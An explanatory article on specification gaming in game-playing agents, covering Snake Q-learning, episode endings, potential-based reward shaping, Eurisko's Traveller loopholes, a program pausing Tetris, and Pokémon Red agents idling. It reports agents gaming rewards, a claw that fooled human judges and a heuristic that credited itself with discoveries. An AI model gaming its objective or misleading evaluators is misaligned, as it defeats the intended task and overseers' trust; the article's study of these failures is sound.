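# How designers stop game-playing agents from pausing, stalling and exploiting loopholes

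## How game-playing agents learn and where unintended shortcuts come from

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses a player's actions in a game. Many such agents learn by reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and over many games comes to favour the actions that earn more reward. Game-playing programs have beaten the best human players at Go and poker. They have also paused *Tetris* just before losing, and one steered a racing boat in circles because circling earned more points than racing. Designers guard against such shortcuts by removing buttons, limiting the length of a game, rewriting the reward, changing the rules or having a person watch the screen. How well each guard works depends on how the agent learns, and the video game Snake is simple enough to show the whole process.

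### Learning to play Snake

The player steers a snake around a walled board. Each piece of food adds a segment to the body, and the snake dies when its head hits a wall or its own body. *Assignment 7* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2020), a programming exercise for students at the University of Illinois, turns the game into a learning problem on a 12-by-12 grid.

The game is the agent's environment, a term that also covers the code that passes observations and rewards to the agent. Play runs in a loop. The agent receives an observation, which in this exercise consists of eight facts: whether a wall is next to the snake's head horizontally or vertically, where the food lies along each axis, and whether each of the four neighbouring squares holds part of the body. The agent then moves the snake up, down, left or right. It receives a reward of +1 for food, −1 for death or −0.1 for any other step,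 along with the next observation.

A policy is the rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each situation. Here the policy comes from a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every pair of a situation s and an action a. The number estimates how much reward will follow if the snake takes that action there. After each step the agent corrects the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

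In this formula, r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, "max" picks the best entry available from there, α sets the size of the correction, and γ is the discount factor, explained below. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest entry. However, the University of Illinois' *CS 440/ECE 448 Assignment 7* (2021), the next year's edition of the exercise, explains that during training the agent first takes any action it has tried too few times, whatever its entry. This exploration helps agents find good moves that nobody taught them, but it also leads them to loopholes. The formula does not distinguish loopholes from good moves, because it includes the reward but not the designer's intent.

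One run of play from a starting position to an ending is an episode. Within it the agent maximises the return, which is the sum of all later rewards, with each one multiplied by γ, a number below 1, for every step of delay. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write it in this form:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ can determine which unintended behaviour an agent learns. Suppose a snake has not yet learned to reach food and receives a reward of −0.1 at each step. If it circles forever, its return is −0.1/(1 − γ). If it runs straight into a wall, its return is −1. The two returns are equal at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.7, circling returns about −0.33, so it is better than dying. At γ = 0.99, circling returns −10, so dying as quickly as possible is better.

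In the ordinary game a snake can loop forever without consequence, as noted in a student project at Temple University. The Illinois exercise therefore has a stuck timer, a rule that ends an episode after a set time without progress. After 1,568 steps without food, the snake starves and the agent receives a reward of −1. This penalty is a weak deterrent because the eight facts the agent receives don't include the number of steps since the last meal, so it cannot tell when it is about to starve, and discounting shrinks a penalty 1,500 steps away to almost nothing. The timer does end a useless game so that the next one can start. Another edition of the University of Illinois exercise, with a board of 18 by 10 squares, sets the limit at eight times the number of squares, or 1,440 steps. The hobby project AI Hydra instead multiplies the snake's length by a set factor, which gives a long snake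 more moves for its detours.

### Two ways for an episode to end

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper on a standard software library for such environments, distinguishes termination, when the state of the game ends the episode, as when the snake hits a wall, from truncation, when a time limit cuts off a game that could have continued. The 4,000-step limit in InstaDeep's *Snake Environment*, a version for researchers, is a natural case for truncation. The distinction changes the learning formula. No more reward can come after a termination, so the agent counts future reward as zero. If the game was truncated, the agent uses its own estimate of the reward that would have followed.

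Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish terminates the episode, the agent can cross the line at a speed that would wreck the car a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If the finish only truncates the episode, the agent drives more safely, as though the race would continue. Pardo and colleagues saw both effects in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. An agent that could see the remaining time learned to dive forward and fall as time ran out, to gain extra distance. Another agent trained in episodes of only 200 steps but treated each cut-off as a truncation, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

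A designer who adds a time limit therefore also chooses, perhaps without noticing, whether the timer truncates the episode or terminates it. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes a Snake game whose users can set a reward for survival time. Suppose they set it at 0.1 per step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Circling forever is then worth 10. If the timer truncates the episode, the agent still estimates 10, because the update includes the rewards expected after the cutoff, so circling looks as good as before. If the timer terminates the episode, the update leaves those rewards out and the estimate falls. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of simulated walking robots, lists the treatment of these endings among the factors that shape the final policy, and adds that researchers often overlook it or leave it undocumented.

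### Specification gaming and its families

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". This is also called reward hacking. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so the agent flipped the red block over instead.

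Gaming a specification differs from playing badly because it earns the agent a high reward. *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2023) describes an example of bad play, in which a Snake agent would suddenly turn away from an apple with nothing in its path and lose reward by doing so.

In games, these strategies fall into a few types, most of which are possible in Snake. If the game had a pause button and no penalty per step, an agent about to hit a wall could pause to put off the −1 indefinitely. An idling agent leaves the game running but makes no progress. Pardo and colleagues found a simulated robot that stayed in place to collect its bonus for staying alive, and in *PokeRL* (2026) an agent playing *Pokémon Red* spent 41.2% of its episodes in loops before its designers added a guard against them. The snake with γ = 0.99 deliberately dies early, because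 ending the episode avoids further step penalties.

A score loop is a cycle of actions that repeatedly collects reward without advancing the game. The Snake agent that turned away from apples earned +10 for eating one, −100 for death, +1 for each step towards the apple and −1 for each step away. Rewarding or penalising intermediate steps is called reward shaping, and it guides an agent that has never reached an apple. The −1 prevents one such loop. Without it, a short snake circling a block of four squares, with two steps towards the apple and two away, would earn 2 points a lap, so five laps would earn as much as eating an apple.

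*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in machine learning, describes a loop of this sort in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. The designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields, which grow back on some units. The agents let these units recover and then hit them again, instead of destroying them when they could.

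Other agents leave the play area. In a different *StarCraft II* experiment, agents ran out of the zone where the learning program controlled them, and the game's built-in computer player took over and fought competently for them. Some designers eliminate an agent that leaves, as in the multiplayer Snake game of *Battlesnake Challenge* (2020). The documentation for Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, suggests truncating the episode when an agent goes out of bounds.

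The last kind of shortcut exploits faults in the software. An agent playing *Minecraft* found that if it clicked an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory quickly enough, the item appeared in the inventory without being crafted. The agent could not use the item, but the reward function counted it.

### A flawed reward or a loose environment

Dharna and colleagues sort such cases by whether the weakness is in the reward or the environment. In the first kind, the agent stays within the rules but is rewarded for something other than the goal, as with the shields that grow back, so the designer needs to rewrite the reward. In the second, the reward is reasonable, but a bug or missing constraint in the environment lets the agent avoid the challenge, as it did by leaving the control zone. The designer then needs to fix the bug or add an explicit rule where they had relied on common sense.

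Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between flawed rewards and weaknesses in the environment "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the environment specify the task together. The *StarCraft II* designers changed the boundary logic so that the built-in player could no longer step in, so the case counts as a weakness of the environment. Dharna and colleagues write that if the designers had instead penalised the agents for handing over control, the same behaviour would have counted as a flawed reward. In an early hide-and-seek game without edges, the hiders grabbed a wall and ran away behind it for ever. The researchers enclosed the space and added a penalty for going outside it, so that case fits either class. The boat race exploit also depended on the environment, although it looks like a pure scoring error, because it needed a lagoon where the targets kept coming back.

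The classification thus describes repairs better than faults, so it is useful for choosing between repairs but a poor basis for counting how often each kind of fault occurs.

### Where a designer can step in

A single benchmark can combine several kinds of guard. The one in *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) uses the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games. The console's twelve buttons include START, which pauses the game. Nichol and colleagues list eight button combinations as essential, and none includes START, so an agent limited to them cannot pause. They explain the list only by saying that few combinations make sense in Sonic. An episode ends when Sonic completes the level, loses a life or has played 4,500 timesteps, about five minutes.

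The agent receives up to 9,000 points for progress to the right, plus a bonus for finishing that starts at 1,000 and shrinks to zero at the time limit. The bonus is meant to encourage speed, but according to a footnote in the paper, discounting may make it negligible to the agent. With γ = 0.99, the value used in one of the paper's baselines, 1,000 points received 1,000 timesteps later (a little over a minute of play) count for about 0.04.

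Nichol and colleagues also delay each action by one frame with a probability of 0.25, because a fixed script can often beat a game that never varies. Even with these delays, a simple program that ignores the screen and replays its best button sequences averaged 1,904 points on the test levels, while PPO, a standard learning algorithm, averaged 1,489 without prior training on other levels. Human players averaged 7,438.

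Final scoring is separate from the training reward. The Sonic baselines trained on a modified reward that did not punish backtracking, but the benchmark scored them on the original reward. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) uses a stricter approach for puzzle-like games. Each episode stops after 3L + 10 actions, where L is the length of the shortest solution. Invalid moves and restarts count as actions, and the score is the share of episodes solved.

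| Where | What the designer changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action set | Which buttons the agent can press | Nichol and colleagues: no START among the essential combinations |
| End of the episode | When play stops, and whether by termination or truncation | Wu and colleagues: starvation after 1,568 steps without food |
| Reward | What earns or costs points in training | *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*: −1 for a step away from the apple |
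| Rules or physics | What can happen in the game | *Battlesnake Challenge*: health falls by one each turn, and a snake with none left is out |
| Human supervision during play | Which actions a person blocks or corrects | A watcher overrides a turn into the wall |
| Final scoring | How the designer judges the finished agent | *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*: wasted moves count towards the cap |

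Agents can also fool people. In one experiment, people compared video clips of a simulated claw to decide whether it was grasping an object, and their judgments served as the reward. The agent learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object, so the claw only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added visual cues to help the judges estimate depth.

### What counts as unintended

All of this assumes that someone can tell a loophole from a good idea, but no measurement settles which is which. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a kind of move on the fifth line that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver of DeepMind recalled that Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and Go players now study the move, which became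 famous as Move 37. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped Lego block on one spectrum of unexpected solutions, and admit that they have no objective way to distinguish between them.

They do offer a guide, which is whether the specification was right. In Go, winning is the whole aim, so a strange move that wins still serves that aim. In the stacking task, the height of a block's underside was only a proxy for stacking. But this guide does not settle every case. The *StarCraft II* agents that handed their troops to the built-in player were increasing an unshaped reward, and they were doing well by the game's own standard. The researchers objected because they wanted to train agents to control the troops, a goal that was not part of the game.

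Purposes also differ from person to person. Krakovna and colleagues write that a loophole is a good sign for someone testing a learning algorithm on Atari games, because the algorithm has found a new way to reach the objective it was given. For someone who needs the blocks stacked, a loophole is a fault to fix. Speedrunners, who compete to finish a game as fast as possible, value a glitch that carries them through a wall in one category of run and forbid it in another.

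The same holds for simulated walking robots. Designers commonly end the episode when the robot's torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time on robots that have already fallen. Sumeet Batra's team removed that rule because they wanted to find as many different gaits as possible. The robot immediately fell over and slid along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues classify this as an exploit, but it was also a discovery for a search meant to produce variety, and the usual height limit would have ended the episode before anyone saw it.

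## Early repairs to rules and rewards, 1981–1999

In July 1981 the computer program Eurisko won a national war-game tournament in San Mateo, California, with a fleet that exploited gaps in the rules. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982. Eurisko's creator, the Stanford University computer scientist Douglas Lenat, published two papers in 1983 that record which fleet designs led to which rule changes. Programs that learned from rewards had similar problems in the 1990s. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way to add rewards without creating a loop that a program could repeat to raise its score.

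### Eurisko and the Traveller tournaments

The tournament used a science-fiction game called *Traveller*. Each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 warships. More than a hundred pages of rules set the costs and constraints, and every ship has about 50 parameters. The battles need little tactical skill, so the better design usually wins.

Eurisko designed its fleet by search rather than reinforcement learning. In *EURISKO*, Lenat says the search began with a conventional fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. The program altered the fleet, discarded illegal designs and simulated battles between different versions. After each battle it compared the winner with the loser and wrote heuristics, or rules of thumb, to guide later changes. Every morning Lenat deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He credited himself with 60% of the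 win and Eurisko with 40%, but added that the program had found all the loopholes. The journalist George Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000.

Eurisko's search ended with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Almost all the other entrants used about 20 ships with huge guns, close to the design the game's publishers had calculated was best. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost five. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and its opponent had one.

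Some of Eurisko's advantages depended on details that would make no sense in a real navy. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, enough for the ship to fight on as before. Most ships also carried a single laser, which was useless as a weapon but absorbed damage.

One ship in Eurisko's fleet was there only to survive. It was tiny, unarmed and so agile that no ordinary enemy could hit it. Eurisko found the idea by accident, when the last survivor of a simulated battle was a lifeboat that the winning fleet could not destroy. In the final round of the tournament, Lenat told his opponent that if Eurisko's fleet were losing, this ship would hold the front line alone while the others withdrew, repaired themselves and came back to start the battle again. The rules set no limit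 on how often they could do this. The plan was a form of stalling, or delaying play to avoid a loss. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered before Lenat had to use it.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to block particular designs that had succeeded the year before. They banned repairs, which according to *EURISKO* made the unhittable ship nearly worthless. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, instead says that the ship was no longer legal, and describes two more changes. Eurisko's fleet had included fighters that needed no carrier because they had just enough equipment to launch themselves, which they then discarded. The new rules banned these fighters. The old rules had also required every fleet to hold back some ships to carry fuel. Eurisko's fleet used warships for this and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The organisers made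 the swap slower.

They also announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament, Lenat told Johnson. In 1981 that would have been too little time for Eurisko to find a winning fleet, but by 1982 it had general heuristics that still applied under the new rules. One was to choose a value nearly, but not quite, as extreme as the rules allowed. Using it, Eurisko quickly designed a ship with great firepower and practically no defence, which played a key part in the new fleet. Most of the other ships were very fast and had no armour at all, the opposite of the previous year's. Experienced players jeered at both fleets. The opponent in the 1982 final resigned without firing a shot.

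Lenat judged that the new rules introduced more loopholes than they eliminated, though he gives no count. One loophole let a damaged ship fire on itself and sink so that it would not reduce the agility of the whole fleet. The second victory shows that the new rules still left plenty to exploit.

In *EURISKO*, Lenat looked forward to the 1983 tournament, for which the organisers had already banned fuel tanks that a ship could jettison. Eurisko never entered. Lenat later told Johnson that the organisers had asked him not to compete and had said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won, so he stayed away. If Lenat's account is accurate, the organisers gave up trying to write rules that Eurisko could not exploit and kept the program out instead.

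### A heuristic that took credit

Another loophole was in how Eurisko scored its own heuristics. The program gave each one a "worth" of up to 1,000, which was meant to reflect how useful it had been. H59, one of the first heuristics Eurisko created, soon reached 999. Lenat examined it and found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

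Eurisko's heuristics had full access to its code, so they could have altered any rule Lenat wrote against this. He instead moved a small part of the code to a protected level that the rest of the program could not modify. This was meant to block a whole class of loopholes, including ones nobody had seen yet. Although Lenat had designed Eurisko to modify itself, he probably lost little by restricting it. He had hoped it would improve its own control code, but every attempt had produced bugs.

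Protected code stops a heuristic from tampering with the scoring but does not make the scores a better measure of usefulness. Eurisko also had faults unrelated to credit. Another heuristic was a rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. It was machine-made itself, and by luck Eurisko deleted it early.

### Tic-tac-toe on an infinite board

In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to compete at tic-tac-toe with five in a row on an infinitely large board. Most programs searched through possible moves, but one used a neural network, a set of simple connected units, evolved by keeping and varying the versions that did best. The network could choose squares at enormous distances. Versions that immediately played a very distant move won many games, so evolution favoured them. The opposing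 programs enlarged their stored copies of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

A stored board a million squares wide and a million squares high has a trillion squares, far more than a computer of the time could hold. The weakness was in the other players' software, since winning was the right thing to reward and the distant move was legal. The organisers could have limited how far away a move could be, but the board would then no longer have been infinite. The opponents could also have avoided the problem by storing only the occupied squares.

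### The circling bicycle

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle while riding it to a goal 1,000 metres away. The goal was too far for a beginner to reach by chance, so they used reward shaping. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal, but it learned to ride in circles.

The bicycle circled because the bonus rewarded it for approaching the goal on one half of each circle and did not penalise it for moving away on the other half. If the bonus were one point per metre of approach, a circle 20 metres across would earn 20 points a lap. Without discounting, 50 laps would earn as much as the whole ride to the goal, and the agent could keep circling to earn more. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) mentions a similar failure in a soccer-playing robot that was rewarded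 for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

An obvious repair is to penalise the agent for moving away by as much as it is rewarded for approaching, as with the apple-hunting Snake agent's rewards of +1 and −1. This removes nearly all of the gain from moving back and forth, but discounting leaves a little. If the agent steps towards the apple and then away, the penalty comes one step later than the reward, so at γ = 0.99 it counts for only 0.99. Each round trip therefore gains 0.01, and repeating it forever is worth about 0.5. This hardly matters beside an apple worth 10, but could matter in a game with smaller rewards.

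### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of bonus that removes the gain completely. The designer first gives every state s of the game a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the potential to a topographic map that guides the agent uphill. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

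F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. After discounting, the three extra rewards contribute:

- first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second step: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third step: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first term on each line cancels the last term on the next line. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. Only two terms remain, and after T steps the total is

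γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The total depends on where the agent started, where it is now and how many steps it has taken, but not on its route. If the agent has returned to its starting state, s_T = s₀ and the total is −(1 − γᵀ)Φ(s₀), which is a loss when the potential is positive. If the agent goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, γᵀ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. The shaping therefore subtracts the same amount from every policy's return, so the policies that were best without it are still the best.

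A game with two squares, A and B, shows the difference. The agent starts on A and can move to B. From B, it can go back to A or step onto the goal, which gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. Without a bonus, an agent that goes straight to the goal earns a return of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while one that moves back and forth between A and B earns 0.

If the designer now adds a naive bonus of 1 for every step closer to the goal, with no penalty for a step away, the direct route returns 1 + 0.9 × (1 + 3) = 4.6. Moving back and forth earns 1 on every second step, which adds up to 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, so the best policy is never to reach the goal.

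A potential could be used instead, with Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = 2 and a value of 0 once the episode has ended. The step from A to B then earns 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, and the step back earns 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1. Discounting the second step gives 0.8 − 0.99 = −0.19 for the round trip. Repeating the round trip forever gives a total of −1, which matches the formula's value of −Φ(A). On the direct route, the final step earns 3 for the goal and a shaping reward of −2, so the return is 0.8 + 0.9 × (3 − 2) = 1.7.

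| Extra reward | Back and forth forever | Straight to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.7 |
| Naive bonus | 5.26 | 4.6 |
| Potential | −1 | 1.7 |

With the potential, both returns are exactly 1 lower than with no bonus at all, so the direct route is still ahead by 2.7.

Porteus had already established a similar result in 1975, according to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*. The notes add that if the potential of each state equals the best return available from there, every state in the shaped problem has a value of zero. The agent then only needs to compare the immediate shaped rewards, because no later reward can change its choice. But the designer would have to solve the game first to know that potential.

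Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent can get the same help without any extra reward. In the Snake exercise, the designer would fill in the table of Q(s, a) with the potentials before training starts. The agent then makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives the shaping rewards. A potential is thus equivalent to a first guess about which states are good, which later experience can correct.

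Researchers have since extended the formula to potentials that depend on the action or change over time. The original version is still used to prevent loops. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for a navigation agent that might otherwise circle a single checkpoint forever.

### Where the guarantee stops

The proof leaves one term, γᵀΦ(s_T), that depends on the agent's final state. This term shrinks toward zero in an endless game but can be large if an episode ends early, so the designer must set the potential Φ to zero once the game has ended.

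The two-square game can be changed so that a pit replaces the goal. Entering the pit gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. Without shaping, walking into the pit returns −0.9 and moving back and forth returns 0, so the agent should stay out. If the designer gives the pit a potential of 3 because it is one square further along, walking into it returns 0.53 and moving back and forth returns −1, so the agent walks in. If the pit's potential is zero, walking in returns −1.9, which is worse than the −1 from moving back and forth, so the agent stays out.

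When an episode is truncated, the designer should instead keep the last potential, because the agent then adds its own estimate of later reward. If that estimate is accurate, shaping has lowered it by Φ(s_T), which cancels the leftover term. Setting the potential to zero would penalise the agent for being close to the goal when time ran out. At γ = 0.99 and a limit of 200 steps, the penalty would be about 13% of the potential.

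Even when the ends of episodes are handled correctly, individual shaping rewards can favour the wrong action. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) examines an agent crossing a grid with deadly lava. The potential is negative and rises towards zero at the goal. Halfway there, a step into the lava earns a shaping reward of about +0.5, because the episode ends and the potential jumps to zero. The best step towards the goal earns only about +0.12. Over a whole episode the shaping rewards add up to the same total either way, so lava is never the best choice. But early in training, an agent estimates later rewards poorly, so the larger immediate reward could mislead it.

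A negative potential can also reward an agent for standing still. In the same study, one based on the number of steps left to the goal gives the agent a small bonus even for bumping into a wall, and the bonus grows with the agent's distance from the goal. The agent gains nothing in the long run, since it would collect the same total by walking to the goal. A naive bonus is worse because moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares in this grid would earn a discounted total of about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal.

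The theorem establishes which policies are best but does not guarantee that the agent will find one. In *RECREG* (2026), a study of agents that must obey safety rules, one form of potential-based shaping made learning slightly less stable, and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy. A different method, based on cycles, reached the best policy.

Potential-based shaping also preserves every loophole in the original reward. The Snake agent that ran into a wall to escape its step penalties would still do so, because the shaping lowers the returns for circling and for dying by the same amount. The racing boat would also keep circling, because the points it collected were part of its original reward. Potential-based shaping keeps designers from adding a new score loop while trying to help the agent learn, but to remove an existing loop, they have to change the original reward or the rules of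 the game.

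## Pausing and idling, from Tetris in 2013 to Pokémon Red in 2026

When a loophole depends on one button, a designer can remove that button without changing the reward or the rules, and the pause button is the obvious candidate. In 2013 a program that played old Nintendo games paused *Tetris* just before losing and never resumed, but its author was reluctant to remove the button. *PokeRL* (April 2026) removed the pause button from its *Pokémon Red* agent's controls, and also penalised idling and repetition. Removing a button is simple and hard to get around, but in *Pokémon Red* the same button opens a menu that the player needs later in the game.

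### A program that learned which numbers go up

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) described a way to automate games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console. The paper appeared on 1 April at a humorous conference, but the program was real. It had no built-in information about any particular game. The console has only 2,048 bytes of general memory, where games store values such as the score, the number of lives and the player's position at fixed locations. Murphy played each game briefly and recorded the inputs. The program then looked for values in memory that tended to rise during the recording, because Murphy assumed that winning always means some number going up.

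A single number is often not enough to measure progress. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the level number falls from 4 to 1 when the player moves from World 1 to World 2. The program therefore used ordered lists of memory locations and compared their values in dictionary order, using later locations only to break ties. With the world number first, World 2-1 ranks above World 1-4. The program made many such lists from different parts of the recording and gave more weight to those that rose most between its beginning and end. Together, the weighted lists formed the program's objective, which served the same purpose as a learning agent's reward.

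The program chose its inputs by search. It ran each game in an emulator, software that imitates the console and can save and restore a game's state, so the program could try a sequence of buttons, score the result and go back. It built the sequences mainly from ten-frame pieces (a sixth of a second) of Murphy's own play.

The program kept 40 candidate futures, each 50 to 800 frames long. The first ten frames of each were a possible next move. For each move, the program tried every future after it and added up the scores of the futures that raised the objective. It then played the move with the highest total, discarded some of the worst futures and replaced others with altered copies of the best one. The program took an hour to compute a thousand frames, about 16 seconds of play.

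### Why a paused game looked like progress

Many games keep numbers in memory that rise whatever the player does, such as a frame count or a cursor that marks the current place in the music. These values also rose while Murphy was playing, so they could enter the objective alongside the score. Murphy's graph of the objectives learned for *Tetris* appears to include several frame counters, which climb smoothly from beginning to end. The music cursor keeps moving while a game is paused, and Murphy suggests that this made pausing look like modest progress.

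The program had learned from the recordings to press Start. *Bubble Bobble* needs two presses of Start before play begins, and the second press became one of the inputs available to the search.

On its last life in *Bubble Bobble*, the program paused whenever its prospects looked bad. During one pause of about a thousand frames, the dinosaur and the monsters stood still, but the search continued. Each round used up ten frames of each future and added new ones. The pause gave the search about a hundred extra rounds at the same position, and it eventually found a good future by chance. The program then resumed play, followed that future and quickly killed three monsters. It went on to reach level 5, further than Murphy's recording, which stopped at the start of level 4.

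In *Tetris* the program played very badly. Placing a piece earns a few points, which the program probably counted as progress, so it stacked pieces quickly and never completed a line. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it pressed Start and left the game paused. The difference from *Bubble Bobble* was probably that no good future remained. Every future that resumed play ended in defeat, while the counters kept rising in those that stayed paused.

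### Skipping a turn instead of removing Start

Murphy wanted a solution to "the start button problem" but wrote, "I don't feel good about simply blacklisting it." He meant the program to work on any game without custom rules, and pausing had helped it play *Bubble Bobble*. He proposed letting the program skip its turn by committing to an empty sequence of inputs. The search could then replace bad futures without advancing the game or pressing Start.

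The paper lists this as future work and reports no test of it. It would probably have replaced the useful pauses in *Bubble Bobble*. It would not have fixed *Tetris*, because a program whose futures all end in defeat could skip turns forever, leaving the screen just as frozen. Pausing would also still have scored slightly better than skipping a turn, because the counters rise during a pause but not during a skipped turn. Murphy would therefore have needed to remove the counters from the objective or block Start as well.

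The program could also idle without pausing. During development, all 40 futures sometimes came to consist only of waiting. After each move that seemed to make progress, the program gave that sequence of buttons more weight when building new futures. The counters rose while the program pressed nothing, so waiting gained weight and appeared in more futures, which gave the program more chances to choose it again. Removing Start would not have prevented this. Murphy instead set a maximum and minimum weight for every sequence and made some futures ignore the weights, 5 out of 40 in the final settings. These changes kept other moves in the search, but waiting still counted as progress.

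An earlier version of Murphy's program had idled because it judged a position by the worst of several random futures. This made Mario jump over enemies, but it also made him hesitate in front of pits. Under such a rule, Mario could stay safe for a long time by standing at the start of the level until the clock ran out. Murphy added a score for the best future and later dropped the worst-case score, reasoning that a player who knows a better plan doesn't have to follow a bad one.

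### When pausing pays

Murphy's program paused because its objective measured the wrong things. An agent trained with reinforcement learning can have a reason to pause even if its reward correctly penalizes losing.

Suppose a loss costs 1 and every other step costs c. The agent is about to lose. If it lets the game continue, its return is −1. If it pauses forever, its return is −c/(1 − γ), as for the snake that circled forever. Pausing is better if c/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which means that

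c < 1 − γ

With γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.01. If there is no step penalty, pausing forever returns 0 and beats losing at any discount factor. A larger penalty for losing raises the threshold. With a penalty of 10, it is 0.1, so a step penalty that used to deter pausing may no longer be enough.

The obvious repair is to set c above the threshold. But the same threshold also determines whether an agent in a hopeless position should hold out or give up. Suppose the agent can't avoid losing and can't earn anything else, but can delay the loss by n steps. Its return is then

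−c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) − γⁿ

Compared with losing at once, the agent gains

(1 − γⁿ) × (1 − c/(1 − γ))

The first factor is positive for any delay, so only the second decides whether the agent gains or loses by waiting. It is positive when c is below 1 − γ and negative when c is above it. A step cost high enough to stop the agent from pausing therefore also makes a quick loss better than a slow one. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

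| Step cost c | Lose now | Lose after 100 steps | Pause forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.37 | 0 |
| 0.005 | −1 | −0.68 | −0.50 |
| 0.01 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.02 | −1 | −1.63 | −2 |

This is why the Snake agent with γ = 0.99 and a step cost of 0.1 did best by running into a wall.

The step cost can also reward an agent for deliberately losing a game it could still win. Suppose a game will be decided in 100 steps, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the agent has an 80% chance of winning. With a step cost of 0.02 and a discount factor of 0.99 per step, playing on returns about −1.05 on average. Losing immediately returns −1, so the agent does better by losing on purpose.

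A designer can avoid much of this trade-off by penalizing only the steps on which the game stands still. MiniHack's *Reward Function*, a documentation page for a toolkit that builds small dungeon games, describes such a penalty. By default, the agent receives −0.01 for a step on which the game's timer does not advance, such as walking into a wall, 0 for an ordinary step, and +1 for reaching the staircase. An agent that fights on in a hopeless position receives no extra penalty, so it has no reason to die early.

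The size of the penalty still matters. Death is worth 0 by default in MiniHack, so an agent has no loss to delay by pausing. If a designer changed that to −1 and used γ = 0.99, the 0.01 penalty would make pausing forever exactly as bad as dying. The penalty also doesn't affect an agent that wastes time while the timer runs, for instance by walking back and forth. MiniHack relies on an episode length limit for that.

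### Bonuses for standing still in Pokémon Red

In *Pokémon Red*, a 1996 role-playing game for the Game Boy, the player walks between towns, catches and trains creatures called Pokémon, and fights the leaders of eight gyms. An agent has no final defeat to postpone, because if every Pokémon in the party faints, the player returns to the last healing centre visited, or home, and carries on. The game takes a new player about 25 hours, so designers add many small bonuses to guide the agent. These bonuses caused most of the idling and repetition in the early agents.

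Peter Whidden, an independent programmer, released a video in October 2023 about an agent that played Pokémon Red. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, the agent earned a reward whenever the screen looked noticeably different from what it had seen before. The reward was meant to encourage exploration, but animated water also changed the screen, so the agent stood and watched it. Whidden later released a second version of the code in *PokemonRedExperiments*, under the username PWhiddy. This version instead rewarded the agent for reaching new map coordinates, which it couldn't do by standing still.

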